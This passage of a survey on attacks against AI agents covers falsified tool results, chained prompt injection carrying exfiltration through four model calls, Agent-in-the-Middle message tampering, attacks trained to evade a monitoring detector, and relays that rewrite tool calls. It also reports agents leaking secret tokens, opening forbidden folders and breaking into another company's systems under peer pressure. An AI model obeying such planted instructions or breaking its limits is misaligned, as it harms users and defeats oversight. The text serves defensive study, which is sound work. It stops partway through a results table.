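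A larger set of tasks also includes inverted ratios, wrong denominators, omitted filters and wrong units. *RITE* (2026), a benchmark for shopping agents, uses similar categories and adds near-duplicates, where the tool returns an item that closely resembles the right one. Checking whether a number is plausible may catch a badly scaled total, but not a label swap. In one of Tao and Yin's tasks, the agent received the treatment group's result labelled as the control group's and repeated the error. Another agent, with a checklist, went back to the rows and corrected the label.

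The main test has 118 tasks, which Tao and Yin ran with a GPT model in three agent frameworks.

| Framework | Success with true results | Success with altered results | Adopted unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 99% | 67% | 37.6% |
| smolagents | 98% | 59% | 52.9% |
| AutoGen | 92% | 66% | 26.7% |

The drops in success of 26 to 39 percentage points understate the effect of an altered result, because they include runs in which the agent never received one. With smolagents, the proxy altered a result in 87 of the 118 runs. If it didn't affect the other 31, success in those 87 fell by about 53 points (39 × 118/87).

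The 118 tasks are also less varied than their number suggests, since many are variants of one another. Tao and Yin group them into 87 templates over 30 tables. An audit of their records found that in 204 of the 3,319 alterations recorded across all their experiments, the proxy had not made the intended change, usually because it had reversed the sign of the wrong number. Excluding those cases raises the rates of unchecked adoption slightly, to between 29% and 55%.

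### GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6

Tao and Yin compared three models on a smaller set of 34 numerical tasks and 24 tasks about labels and meanings. The figures are averages over the same three frameworks.

| Model and type of task | Success with true results | Success with altered results | Adopted unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, numerical | 99% | 49% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, numerical | 99% | 78% | 20% |
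| Qwen3.6-35B, numerical | 86% | 53% | 40% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, labels and meanings | 100% | 65% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, labels and meanings | 94% | 85% | 10% |
| Qwen3.6-35B, labels and meanings | 100% | 67% | 35% |

GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did equally well on the numerical tasks when the tools' results were unaltered. When results were altered, GPT-5.4-mini's score fell by 50 points and Claude's by 21, even though Claude received altered results in more of its numerical runs (87%, compared with 77% for GPT-5.4-mini). A model's performance with unaltered results is therefore a poor guide to how it will cope with altered ones. The comparison doesn't show that one company's models are safer than another's, because GPT-5.4-mini is a small model and Tao and Yin did not test larger models in the same family.

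The framework matters too. GPT-5.4-mini solved 32% of the numerical tasks with altered results in LangGraph, but 62% in smolagents. On the tasks about labels and meanings, it did better in LangGraph, solving 79% compared with 46% in smolagents.

### Believing a false answer after checking it

ToxicBench counts cases where an agent adopts a false result unchecked separately from cases where it checks the result and still gives the false answer. A check counts only if the agent does something after the altered result that produces new evidence, such as recomputing a total from the rows. That evidence can also be false. Writing "verified" or remarking generally that the result may need checking doesn't count.

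Tao and Yin studied this by having the proxy alter each suitable result with a probability of 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. All the agents in this experiment did each task twice. At 100%, their scoring program found no unchecked adoption in any type of task, but in every type some agents gave the false answer after a check. A developer who monitored only whether agents check their results would have missed these errors.

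Across all four probabilities, agents gave the false answer after a check in 101 of 1,572 runs. In 78 of the 101, every relevant check had returned altered data. In the other 23, at least one check returned unaltered data, but the scoring program could confirm that this data contained the right answer in only one run. The agents may have ignored good evidence in a few of the 101 runs, but in most they never received any.

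### Second attempts, instructions and checklists

In a separate experiment with Claude Haiku 4.5 on the 118 tasks, Tao and Yin compared three ways to make an agent check its work. A plain second attempt gives the same question to a fresh run that doesn't see the first answer, then uses the second run's answer. With a verification instruction, the second run also receives the first answer as an untrusted claim and must check it against the source data. The checklist method adds a list of possible errors to the prompts of both runs, such as errors in units, filters, denominators, labels and dates. The proxy altered only the first suitable result in each task.

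| Method | Success with altered results | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Single run | 89% | 17 seconds |
| Plain second attempt | 100% | 36 seconds |
| Verification instruction | 90% | 34 seconds |
| Checklist | 97% | 40 seconds |

Telling an agent to check its work surprisingly scored lower than just asking again, but some of the difference is probably a scoring error. Two people graded the answers to 20 tasks by hand, ten of them new. With altered results, they gave the verification instruction 100%, where the scoring program had given it 80%. They also gave the plain second attempt 100% and the single run 80%. The hand grading therefore supports the advantage of a second run over a single one, but not the program's ranking of the three methods.

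The proxy's behaviour also favours a second attempt, because in most cases it made its one change during the first run. The second run therefore usually read true data, whatever its prompt. On 16 tasks, Tao and Yin gave the proxy another chance to alter data in the second run. The number of tasks solved fell from 16 to 15 for the plain second attempt, from 14 to 13 for the verification instruction and from 16 to 13 for the checklist. With so few tasks these drops could be chance, and the single run had solved all 16, so this test is weak evidence.

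Another experiment separates the effect of the prompt from that of the data much better. Tao and Yin wrote 24 questions about three public tables on penguins, cars and bicycle hire. Each answer was a number, which the tool returned in three formats. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 20 of the 24 questions correctly when the proxy altered only one format, and none when it altered all three.

After these wrong answers, Tao and Yin had the model either start again or review its earlier work, twice per question, and supplied a new result from the same query. With a true result, the model was right in all 48 fresh attempts and in 47 of 48 reviews (the other ran out of steps). With a false result, it was wrong in all 48 fresh attempts and all 48 reviews.

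The model could still have found the right answer despite the false results. The proxy altered only the answer to one query and left the rows and all other queries unchanged, so the model could have calculated an average from a sum and a count. The prompt also included a warning that tool outputs might be inaccurate. Yet in the 96 runs with a false second result, the model never successfully made any other query. When the second result was true, 10 of the 48 reviews included one.

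### When a repeat check can help

A short calculation shows what a check needs. Suppose the first result is false. Let q be the probability that the check also returns a false result, and r the probability that the agent ends with the right answer if the check returns a true one. If the agent can recover only through the check, then

P(recovery) = (1 − q) × r

In the experiment with the public tables, r was 48/48 for fresh attempts and 47/48 for reviews. When the check was certain to be false, q was 1, so recovery was zero whatever the value of r. A better prompt can increase r, but it can reduce q only if it leads the agent to a different source.

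Suppose a tool returns a false account number for 20 of 100 invoices. If the errors are random and independent, q is 0.2, and a second call returns a false number for only about 4 of those 20. If the tool always alters the same 20 invoices, q is 1, and the second call and every later one confirm all 20 false numbers.

Even with random errors, the agent has to compare the two results. If it just uses the second one, as Tao and Yin's second attempt did, it will still be wrong for about 20 of the 100 invoices, because the second call is as likely to fail as the first. Both results will be true for about 64 invoices, one will be false for 32, and both will be false for 4. The agent then has to settle the 32 disagreements by checking another source or asking a person. Always using the second answer worked in ToxicBench because the proxy stopped after its first change, but a real attacker has no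 reason to stop.

Temporary faults are closer to the random case, so repeating a call is a reasonable defense against them. Malicious tools tend to repeat their errors. The video-search tool in Li and Liao's experiments chose its changes based on the search words, so the same search would return the same false result each time. Even a different tool may not reduce q if it reads the same database or its results pass through the same proxy. ToxicBench can't be used to measure how much an independent source would help, since all its checks go back to the original tables.

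### Tools that damage the stored data

Going back to the original table works only if the table is correct. *MalTool* deals with tools whose own code does the harm, and such code can change stored data as well as the result it returns. Suppose the normaliser can also write to the company's supplier database and replaces the account number there. Even if the agent is suspicious enough to check the database, it will find the same false number. In the calculation, this raises q to 1 for every check that uses the database.

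The damage also outlasts the agent's task, because a false database entry will mislead every person and program that reads it later. A false result would disappear with the conversation unless someone acted on it or saved it. Removing the malicious tool won't repair the entry. The company would need a backup from before the change, or a copy that the tool could not write to, such as the supplier's original letter. The simplest precaution is to deny a tool that only reformats data permission to write to the database.

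### Investment advice from manipulated data

Advice is harder to check than answers to ToxicBench questions, which each have a single right answer that the agent can look up. In *AgentDrift*, Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues (2026) replayed financial conversations with ten users, each with 23 decisions, on seven models. At every step, the agent fetched market data and news about ten stocks and recommended three to five of them. Each stock had a risk score from 1 (defensive) to 5 (speculative). Each conversation ran once with correct data and once with manipulated data, in which the risk scores were false and the headlines biased.

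With manipulated data, 65% to 93% of turns, depending on the model, contained at least one stock that was too risky for the user. Manipulation explains only part of this, because the rate was already high with correct data. A list of three to five stocks drawn from only ten often includes an unsuitable one. Manipulation still increased violations when Wu and colleagues weighted them by severity. An unsuitable stock appeared in the first turn of 69 of the 70 manipulated conversations.

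The usual measure of recommendation quality barely changed because it reflects how relevant the stocks are, but not whether they suit the user's risk tolerance. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it fell from 0.744 to 0.723 on a scale up to 1. A company that relied on this measure would not notice the manipulation.

No agent openly questioned the data in any of the 1,563 manipulated turns that Wu and colleagues examined. Claude Sonnet 4.6 noticed in about five of its 230 turns that the scores were the wrong way round, but used them anyway. Wu and colleagues point out that developers want agents to rely on the data their tools return, since an agent that preferred its own memory to current market data would be useless for most purposes.

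A later version of the study, *Sell Me This Stock*, which Tao and Yin cite, adds an eighth model and tests several defenses. Asking the agent to verify its recommendation failed because the agent checked it against the same manipulated data, so q was again 1. The researchers then had a frontier model compare the data with what it had learned in training. The model flagged the manipulation in 99% to 100% of turns, but the recommendations did not become more suitable.

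This result is more worrying than a failure to detect the manipulation, because the agent had evidence against the data and still followed it. In the calculation above, the comparison with training knowledge brings q close to 0, but r is also close to 0. In Tao and Yin's experiment with public tables, r was close to 1. The difference may arise because their agents received a correct number to replace the false one, whereas a warning that a risk score is wrong leaves the agent with no figure more specific than the false score. Wu and colleagues did not test this explanation. They recommend checking suitability against a data source that the agent cannot influence. To be useful, this check would probably have to block an unsuitable recommendation itself rather than warn the agent.

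### Automatic checks on returned values

A program can check a tool's result before the agent sees it. Wu and colleagues tried one that compares each returned risk score with the correct score and raises an alarm if they differ by more than one point. It caught every change above that limit. Changes of one point or less passed, and led Claude Sonnet 4.6 to recommend an unsuitable stock in 94% of its turns. Biased headlines also passed, because they contain no scores, and they changed the recommendations even when all the numbers were correct. The check also needs a trustworthy score for every stock, and a company that has those scores could give them directly to the agent.

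Most checks can't compare a result with the correct value, so they test whether it meets general expectations about its form and content. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) tests such a system on faults taken from real incidents. The system caught 25 of 30 faults that broke a rule about structured values, such as numbers or required fields, but only 6 of 27 that changed the content of plausible text. It flagged a little under half of all the faults tested, and the agents completed no more tasks with it than without it.

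The same study found that false values spread to later steps in about one in five of the runs where the researchers could trace them. About two thirds of those runs still passed the test for completing the task. Such a system would very likely miss the false account number in the invoice example, because the number has the right length and valid check digits, and the payment goes through.

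## Altering what one model passes to another

A model that works from another model's output often can't see what the first model read. Suppose that in the invoice example one model summarizes the letters between the company and its supplier, and a second model decides from the summary whether to pay. If an attacker deletes the sentence saying that the invoice is in dispute, the second model receives a well-written summary and has nothing to compare it with. Repeating the call helps less here than it does with a tool. Two requests for the same account number should return the same digits, but two unaltered summaries of the same letters will differ in wording and in what they leave out, so a difference between them is little evidence of tampering.

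### A command that travels through four model calls

An attacker doesn't need to control a component on the path if the models themselves pass the attacker's text along. Capitella demonstrated this on the workout planner, which makes four model calls in a row. Users can write only to the first call, but the fourth is the most useful to an attacker because the application displays its free-text output in the user's browser.

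Capitella reached the fourth call with a single request that contained an instruction for each call:

1. The first call output a text that the attacker had written in advance, in the field where the second call looks for the expanded request.
2. That text made the second call pick the part that draws up workout plans, although the original request had opened with a question about something else.
3. The third call drew up a workout plan as structured data, but added an extra field with a sentence in it.
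4. The fourth call read the plan, took the sentence for an instruction and wrote the attacker's text instead of a summary.

In one version, the fourth call's text included an image whose address pointed to the attacker's server and contained the user's encoded profile. When the browser loaded the image, it sent the profile to the attacker. The attack is only useful against another user, so Capitella assumed that the application accepts requests through a web link and that the attacker gets the victim to click it.

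Testers usually send an application many known hostile prompts and look at the final answer, but this gave misleading results for the planner. The standard prompt mentioned earlier worked on the first call, but it looked like a failure because the application then stopped with an error. With another prompt, the first call ignored the hostile part and expanded the harmless opening words into a question about fitness routines, which the second call rejected as unsupported.

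Testing each call separately can miss the weakness. The earlier calls simply copy the sentence meant for the fourth call, so a test for harmful behaviour at the first call may find none. A developer who tests the fourth call will probably use ordinary plans from the third, which contain only numbers. To find the weakness, the developer has to test the fourth call with a plan that an earlier call has already corrupted.

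A longer chain makes the attack less likely to succeed, because every call has to comply. If each of the four calls complied in 90% of attempts, independently of the others, the whole attack would succeed in 66% (0.9⁴). But an attacker can keep trying, so Capitella recommends suspending users who repeatedly trigger the filters. Capitella also recommends rejecting structured output that contains any unexpected field, a check that alone would have stopped this attack at the third call. Capitella built the planner as a demonstration and gives no success rates, so it shows only that such an attack is possible.

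### Agent-in-the-Middle

Agents in many multi-agent systems exchange messages in ordinary prose, which has no list of permitted fields to check. In *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks*, He, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied an attack they call Agent-in-the-Middle, in which an attacker controls some of these messages.

One threat model represents a system as a set of agents A₁ to Aₙ. Each agent Aᵢ has a set Rᵢ of agents that can send it messages and a set Sᵢ of agents that it can send messages to. In the chain A₁ → A₂ → A₃, for example, R₂ contains only A₁ and S₂ contains only A₃. The attacker chooses one victim and controls the messages that reach it, but has no control over the other agents, the links between them, or any tools and databases. The attacker knows the system's task, but not its structure or which models it uses.

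The attacker runs an agent of its own. At exchange t, this agent reads the messages Mₜ on their way to the victim, looks at its own previous instruction Iₜ₋₁ and at its goal G, and writes a new instruction:

Iₜ = a(Iₜ₋₁, Mₜ, G)

Here a is the attacker's agent. The victim receives Iₜ and writes a reply, which goes to the other agents as usual. In a debate, the other agents' answers come back to the victim in the next exchange, so the attacker can see how well the last instruction worked and adjust the next one.

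He et al. justify assuming this kind of access by pointing to systems whose agents run on different servers and communicate over networks that an attacker can eavesdrop on. If TLS protects the connections, the attacker would instead need to control a program that handles the messages unencrypted, such as a message server or relay.

He et al. tested attacks with two goals. In the denial-of-service test, the attacker tried to make the system answer that it could not help. In the targeted test, the attacker tried to produce a particular result. For multiple-choice questions on biology and physics, this was an answer shifted four letters along the alphabet, so that A became E. For programming tasks, it was an extra function that lists the names of the user's files. All the agents ran on GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

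### Success rates by structure

The next table gives attack success rates in AutoGen, one of the two frameworks that He and colleagues used. Each figure is an average across two datasets, rounded to a whole percentage.

| Structure | Altered answers to questions | Extra function in code | Refusal of questions | Refusal of programming tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of three agents | 90 | 96 | 93 | 86 |
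| Tree with two parents and four children | 43 | 90 | 87 | 79 |
| Three agents that all talk to each other | 47 | 94 | 92 | 88 |
| Four agents with random links | 46 | 80 | 80 | 75 |

In the tree, the children discuss the task and report to their parents, who decide on the answer together. In the last two structures, a separate model reads the whole discussion and decides. The victim was the second agent, except in the tree, where it was one of the children.

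He and colleagues conclude that the chain is the most vulnerable structure, because everything after the victim depends on the victim's message. The table supports this for altered answers, where the chain's rate is about twice that of the others. For the other goals, three agents in open discussion did about as badly as the chain. Discussion seems to help only when the other agents notice something to object to. He and colleagues suggest that the other agents accepted an extra function so readily because the program still worked as requested.

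He and colleagues also write that refusals were easier to cause than targeted results on all tasks, but their programming figures contradict this. Across both frameworks, the extra function had a higher success rate than refusals in 15 of 16 comparisons. In Camel, the other framework, the chain again had the highest rates for targeted results. The Camel figures don't settle whether the tree or the open discussion resisted better, because the two biology results are swapped between the main table and later ones.

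The test with altered letters is weak evidence of how well the agents would resist a plausible lie. The questions have four options, so moving an answer by four letters always produces a letter that isn't on the list, which a simple check would catch. A real attacker would rather have the system choose a wrong option that is on the list. The other agents might accept that more easily, since at least one of them may already have considered it.

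The victim's place in the discussion mattered. When the attacker controlled the messages to the third speaker instead of the second, the rate for altered biology answers in AutoGen's open discussion rose from 44% to 95%. In the tree, targeting a parent instead of a child raised it from 41% to 67%. The later the victim speaks, the fewer agents remain who could correct the mistake, so a developer who can protect only some of the messages should start with those that reach the last speakers. The wording of the instruction also mattered. In the open discussion, the rate was 14% with the least persuasive of three versions and 44% with the most persuasive.

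He and colleagues also attacked two existing systems, MetaGPT and ChatDev, in which agents play the roles of people in a software company. In MetaGPT, which works as a chain, the extra function appeared in 76% to 100% of programs, depending on the dataset and on which of four agents was the victim. In ChatDev, the rates were 60% to 69% when the victim was the programmer, 45% to 56% when it was the chief technology officer, and zero when it was the chief executive or the chief product officer.

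He and colleagues attribute the zeros to ChatDev's fixed goal and output for each phase of the work, which leave little room for an instruction to get through. The fixed outputs probably do explain much of the difference. These two agents also take no part in writing code, but neither does MetaGPT's product manager, and attacks through that agent succeeded at least 90% of the time. Fixed outputs may not protect against attacks with other goals. The chief executive might be a very good target for an attacker who wants to change what the program is for, rather than add a function to it.

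### Smaller changes over several rounds

In the Agent-in-the-Middle attack, the victim receives a fairly blunt instruction that a program reading the messages might catch. In *Attack the Messages, Not the Agents*, Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) added such a program and designed an attack to get past it.

Their detector is a language model that examines every message. It asks whether the message fits its sender, whether it is relevant to the task, and whether it contains anything malicious or odd. Let D(m) be 1 if the detector objects to message m, and 0 otherwise. Let Φ measure how well the system does its task, H be the record of messages without interference, and H′ the record with it. In slightly simplified form, the attacker's problem is then to

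maximise Φ(H) − Φ(H′), with D(m′) = 0 for every altered message m′

Yan and colleagues spread their attack over several rounds because a large change to a single message does damage but attracts attention, while a small one may achieve nothing. They trained a small language model on simulated attacks to plan the steps, including when to leave a message unchanged, and required each altered message to stay close to the original.

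They compared this attack with their own runs of Agent-in-the-Middle on systems whose agents used Llama 3.1 70B. The table gives rounded percentages, averaged over six sets of programming, research and question-answering tasks. The last column, also averaged over the three structures, gives their measure of how well the messages escaped the detector.

| Attack | Success in open discussion | Success in a chain | Success in a hierarchy | Escaped detection |
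|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | 80 | 83 | 85 | 74 |
| Agent-in-the-Middle, targeted result | 67 | 74 | 61 | 36 |
| Agent-in-the-Middle, refusal | 69 | 73 | 66 | 21 |

The way Yan and colleagues compared success rates favours their newer attack. They averaged Agent-in-the-Middle's results over its three levels of persuasiveness, including the weakest. They also gave Agent-in-the-Middle fixed goals but let their own attack choose a goal to suit each task, which makes success more likely.

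When Yan and colleagues dropped the requirement that an altered message keep the original's meaning, the share of altered messages that escaped detection fell from 71–79% to 49–54%, while the attack's success rate changed by less than five percentage points. An attacker can therefore keep messages close to the original with little effect on the success rate, which weakens any defense that looks for conspicuous messages.

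The hierarchy did not protect against this attack, whereas the tree had weakened the attack by He and colleagues on questions. This is probably because Yan and colleagues' attacker can pick a different target in each round, while the earlier attacker had to work through the same child throughout.

The attack doesn't need an expensive model either. GPT-4o, without special training, planned attacks that succeeded in 51% to 64% of cases, depending on the tasks. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral 7B, reached 68% to 85% after training.

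The 83% success rate and 74% escape rate are separate averages, so they don't show that most attacks succeed unnoticed. An attack over several rounds has to get several messages past the detector. If each altered message had an independent 74% chance of escaping detection, three would all get through only 41% of the time (0.74³). The detector might still stop many attacks if the system halted at the first alarm, but Yan and colleagues' main results don't include that test.

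### What agents accept from other agents

An altered message does harm only if its recipient acts on it. *The Dark Side of LLMs* tested whether agents will comply with a request from another agent when they would otherwise refuse it. The experiment covered 18 models that were current in July 2025. In each trial, an attacker tried to make an agent install malicious software, delivering the request in one of three ways.

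| How the request arrived | Models that carried it out at least once |
|---|---|
| In the user's prompt | 17 of 18 |
| Hidden in a document that the agent retrieved | 15 of 18 |
| From another agent that had retrieved the document | 18 of 18 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 refused the request when it came from a document, and Llama 4 refused it whether it came from the user or a document. All three carried it out when another agent passed it on. The user, who had asked a harmless question, always got a correct answer and saw no sign that anything else had happened.

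*The Dark Side of LLMs* compares situations that differed in at least two ways besides trust between agents, which it presents as the only difference. The second agent's sole job was to execute the first agent's instructions, so refusing meant failing at its task. It also received only the bare command, whereas the document had included sentences urging the agent to comply, which a model can recognise as manipulation. A cleaner test would give the same executing agent the same bare command twice, labelled once as coming from a user and once as coming from an agent. For someone running such a system, though, the explanation matters less than the fact that the second agent received a dangerous command without the text that might have revealed the danger.

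The figure of 18 out of 18 also depends on a broad definition of "vulnerable", much like Chord's count of vulnerable tools. The researchers tried six versions of the request up to three times each and counted a model as vulnerable if any trial succeeded. The agents' instructions contained little about security beyond a general request to work securely, because the researchers wanted to test the models rather than the skill of whoever writes the instructions.

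### Peer pressure on newer models

More recent experiments measure how often agents comply. In one, described in Head Topics' *AI Agents Breach Security Under Swarm Pressure in AE Studio Tests*, the software company AE Studio tested nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Kimi K3. Each agent had to fix a fault in a pricing service and had orders not to share its secret access token. On a forum, 24 other agents offered to help only if the agent posted its token and ran an installation script.

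Agents posted the token in 15% of 181 trials and ran the script in 24%. On an ordinary help forum, the rates were 2% and 0%. Most of the leaks came from DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3, both open models. About 20 trials per model is too few to rank the others reliably.

Much of the difference between these rates and 18 out of 18 comes from how the two studies count. A model that ran the script in 24% of trials would have a 99% chance of running it at least once in 18 trials, so *The Dark Side of LLMs* would almost certainly have counted it as vulnerable.

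Pressure from other agents can backfire. In *AI agents fall for peer group pressure*, Laurmaa reports an experiment by the security company Check Point on one leading model, which the article does not name. The agent worked in a finance team and needed a file from a folder that its instructions forbade it to open. Before each step, it read messages from ten teammates. When no teammate tried to influence it, it opened the folder in 33% of runs. When teammates urged it to open the folder, arguing that the ban no longer applied, that the delay was costly or that the agent owed them a favour, the rate fell to between 9% and 17%.

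Seeing teammates change their own minds did influence the agent. In a separate series of runs, it opened the folder 44% of the time when no teammate had reversed course and 98% of the time when eight had. Across more than 400 violations, the agent never mentioned a teammate as a reason in its logs.

The teammates did not exist, and Check Point wrote all their messages in advance, so the experiment fairly imitates an attacker who forges messages between agents. Such an attacker can produce eight changes of mind by writing eight messages, without taking over eight agents. A company that reads its agents' logs to find out why they broke a rule might never find those messages. The size of the effect may not carry over to other cases, because Check Point tuned the task so that the agent was undecided at the start. Check Point also sells security products, so independent repetition would be welcome.

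Agents sometimes cite their peers' behaviour as a reason for their own. Laurmaa quotes a message from one agent in the July 2026 incident, in which agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agent recognised that the action was out of bounds but continued anyway, writing "task impossible, peers doing it."

### The Mohiuddin disclosures

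In October 2026, news outlets reported attacks that independent security researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin had demonstrated against systems in real use. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP*, lists systems connected with Google, JPMorgan Chase, Rapid7, Weaviate, the French government's digital service and the US federal government. Mohiuddin found the problems over five months, according to Infobae's *El nuevo peligro de la IA* (2026).

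In an attack that Mohiuddin calls protocol pivoting, the attacker enters through one protocol and uses the trust between components to reach what another protocol makes available. An agent first reads a malicious instruction in some content or during a task, then passes it to a second agent as if it were ordinary work. The second agent trusts requests from inside the organisation, so it carries out the instruction through a tool on an MCP server, although it might have rejected the same request from an outsider. MCP servers can store passwords and keys and can often reach internal systems, so the attacker may gain access to services that are not visible from the internet.

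*ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP* (Antipov, 2026) describes two of the flaws. The more serious one was in Google's MCP Toolbox, which connects agents to databases. The tool followed web redirects without properly checking where they led, so an attacker could make it send requests to internal addresses. Google rated the flaw 8 out of 10 on the standard severity scale and fixed it in version 1.5.0 by restricting the addresses the tool may contact. The other flaw, in a Rapid7 tool for exporting data, let an attacker insert text into a database query. It scored 2.7, and Rapid7 fixed it in September.

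Both flaws are familiar programming errors, and anyone who could send requests to the tools might have exploited them without a second agent. The chain matters because it can deliver a request from an attacker who has no direct access to the tools. The ratings describe the flaws in the tools, not how readily one agent follows another's instructions. Google's fix makes one tool safe to call with a bad address, but it doesn't stop an agent from passing the next malicious instruction to a different tool.

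Markus Vervier of the security company X41 D-Sec objected that protocol pivoting is essentially a form of prompt injection. He seems to be right about the mechanism, and Capitella's nested request had already used models to carry an instruction to a later stage. But the general term doesn't convey that passing an instruction through another agent can make the attack harder to detect. A filter that examines incoming documents can at least treat them as external. After the first agent has restated the instruction in its own words, the second receives an internal request that may not look like an attack.

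The recommended defenses are the same whichever name is correct. Antipov advises developers to treat messages from other agents as untrusted input and to require separate permission for sensitive actions. This removes the advantage the attacker gains from the first agent, because the second no longer carries out a request just because another agent sent it.

### Scoring messages for trust

Developers can also have a program score each message for trustworthiness and hold back those that score badly. Yan and colleagues' detector is a simple version that gives only two grades. It did fairly well against Agent-in-the-Middle, missing 21% to 36% of attacks, but poorly against an attacker who had prepared for it.

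A more elaborate method examines the receiving model's attention weights, the numbers that determine how strongly each part of the input influences what the model writes next. A manipulative message may produce a different pattern of weights from an honest one, and a small program could learn to tell the patterns apart. This might reveal attempts to steer the model that a reader of the text would miss. But it requires access to the model's internal calculations, which companies that sell closed models generally don't provide. The program would also learn from examples of known attacks, so an attacker could train against it much as Yan and colleagues trained against theirs.

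False alarms limit any kind of scoring. Suppose a system sends 1,000 messages a day and an attacker alters ten of them. If a detector catches 26% of altered messages and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones, it will raise about 50 false alarms and two or three real ones each day. The operator will soon stop checking the alarms. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but let more altered messages through.

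Even a very good detector of manipulation could overlook the deletion in the invoice example. The shortened summary fits its sender, is relevant to the task and contains nothing suspicious, so it passes all three of Yan and colleagues' questions. A digital signature could reveal the deletion only if it happened in transit, not if a planted instruction made the first model leave the sentence out. The company could let the second model read the original letters before approving a large payment. The second model could then find the dispute itself, but it would also be exposed to any instructions hidden in the letters, which the summary might have left out.

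## Relays that rewrite tool calls between model and agent

An attacker who runs a relay between a model and an agent can replace the model's correct tool call with another, and the agent's program will run the replacement. Unlike attacks on messages between models, which work only if the receiving model acts on the altered message, this attack doesn't require influencing a model.

### How a relay gets between model and agent

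Developers add the relay themselves. Their reasons include savings, convenience, and restricted or expensive direct access to model providers in some regions, according to *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), a blog post that goes through the full paper by Liu and colleagues. To add a relay, a developer replaces the provider's web address in the agent's settings with the relay's and enters a key from the relay's operator. The agent's TLS connection then ends at the relay, which reads which model the request is for, selects an account with a provider and forwards the request over a second connection. In a textbook man-in-the-middle attack, the attacker has to impersonate the intended server, but here the developer has entered the relay's address, so TLS correctly confirms that the agent has reached the relay.

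A request may pass through several relays in a row. Liu and colleagues give the example of a developer who buys access from a reseller on the Chinese marketplace Taobao. The reseller gets its keys from a larger dealer. The dealer uses the commercial relay OpenRouter, which passes the request to the company that runs the model. The developer chose only the reseller and can't see the other services, yet each of them can read and change the traffic.

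The share of agents that use relays is hard to estimate. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting the Response Path*, put it at roughly 88% of mainstream agents, but their survey doesn't show this. They took the 60 most-used applications on OpenRouter, selected the 25 for which a custom address makes sense, and found that 23 accept one. That is 92%, and it counts every application that allows a custom address, whether or not its users set one. The sample also comes from OpenRouter's own list of customers, and OpenRouter is itself a relay.

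### The agent does not check who wrote the command

Luo and colleagues write a model's reply as r = (x, c). Here x is the text for the user, and c is the execution-bearing field, such as a tool's name and arguments. Let exec(c) be the action that the agent carries out, and let auth(c) be 1 if the chosen model really produced c, and 0 otherwise. A careful agent would follow the rule

run exec(c) only if auth(c) = 1

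In practice, agents run exec(c) for any tool call c in the right format, without checking that c is what the provider sent. Luo and colleagues call this missing check the response-path integrity gap. An agent connected directly to the provider doesn't make the check either, but TLS protects c all the way from the provider to the agent. Adding a relay removes that protection, and the agent still runs c without making the check.

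In the invoice example, x might be "I am paying the supplier's invoice now", while c contains the sum and the account number ending in 3301. The relay delivers c′, with the number ending in 7745. The attack succeeds if

exec(c′) ≠ exec(c) and view(r′) ≈ view(r)

where view stands for everything that the user inspects afterwards. The sentence in x fits either account. If it had named the account, the relay could have changed the text as well, so that the whole reply was consistent.

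Training the model to behave better doesn't help, because the relay changes the tool call after the model has written it. The agent can't detect the change either, because it has neither the original call nor a provider's signature to check.

Liu and colleagues tested four agent programs, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, with a research relay that altered replies. They sent each program 1,000 requests for each type of change. No program checked where the calls came from. The altered calls arrived in a valid format every time the relay changed a command, and 99.6% of the times it replaced the name of a software package. These figures show that the agents accept altered calls as well formed, but a permission prompt or a sandbox (an isolated environment for running code) might still have stopped some of them.

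### What 428 relays did

Liu and colleagues bought access to 28 relays from Taobao, the second-hand marketplace Xianyu and independent web shops, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. They ran a coding agent through each relay in a sandbox, executed every tool call the relay returned, and watched for unexpected network connections, file changes and processes. They counted a relay as injecting code only if it had turned a tool call into a command or software package under an attacker's control.

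| What the relay or its operator did | Paid relays (28) | Free relays (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Injected malicious code into tool calls | 1 | 8 |
| Injected it only under certain conditions | 0 | 2 |
| Used a planted login key for Amazon's cloud | 0 | 17 |
| Emptied a planted cryptocurrency wallet | 0 | 1 |

The two relays in the second row are among the eight in the first. One began to inject code only after 50 requests, so a developer who tried it with ten would have seen no injected code. The other injected code only into projects written in Rust or Go, and only when the agent seemed to be running commands without asking its user. The total of nine is a minimum, because other relays may have had conditions that the tests never met.

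The count of stolen keys is probably too low as well. The researchers could detect a theft only when someone used the key, so an operator who copied a key and kept it for later wouldn't appear in the table. Users can't detect the copying from the replies, because it doesn't change them.

Nine of the 428 relays (2.1%) were malicious, but the sample covers a particular market. Most of the relays came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and most of the free ones were built from one of two open-source templates. The study did not test OpenRouter or companies' private relays. It also does not show whether paid relays are safer than free ones, because it found only one malicious paid relay.

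Liu and colleagues also studied how traffic can reach an attacker through a relay whose operator means no harm. They leaked one of their own OpenAI keys in forums and chat groups that relay operators visit. Other people used the key to generate 100 million tokens (the word fragments providers use to measure text), and the researchers could see the content of more than seven Codex sessions.

The researchers then set up poorly secured relays as decoys on 20 domains and 20 internet addresses. Strangers built these decoys into their own relay services, which sent about two billion tokens through them. The traffic included 440 Codex sessions with 99 login keys. In 401 of these sessions (91%), the agent ran commands without asking the user, so the researchers could have made it run almost anything. The users had configured some other relay and could not see that their traffic passed through a decoy.

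### Defences on the agent's side

Liu and colleagues tested three defences that a developer can add without the provider's help. A policy gate blocks commands that download from domains, or install packages, outside an approved list. Anomaly screening scores each call for suspicious features, such as risky command patterns. An append-only log keeps a record of requests and replies that nobody can edit later. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* gives these results from the paper:

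| Defence | Replaced command | Replaced package | Change made only under certain conditions | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gate | 100% blocked | 100% blocked | not measured | 1.0% |
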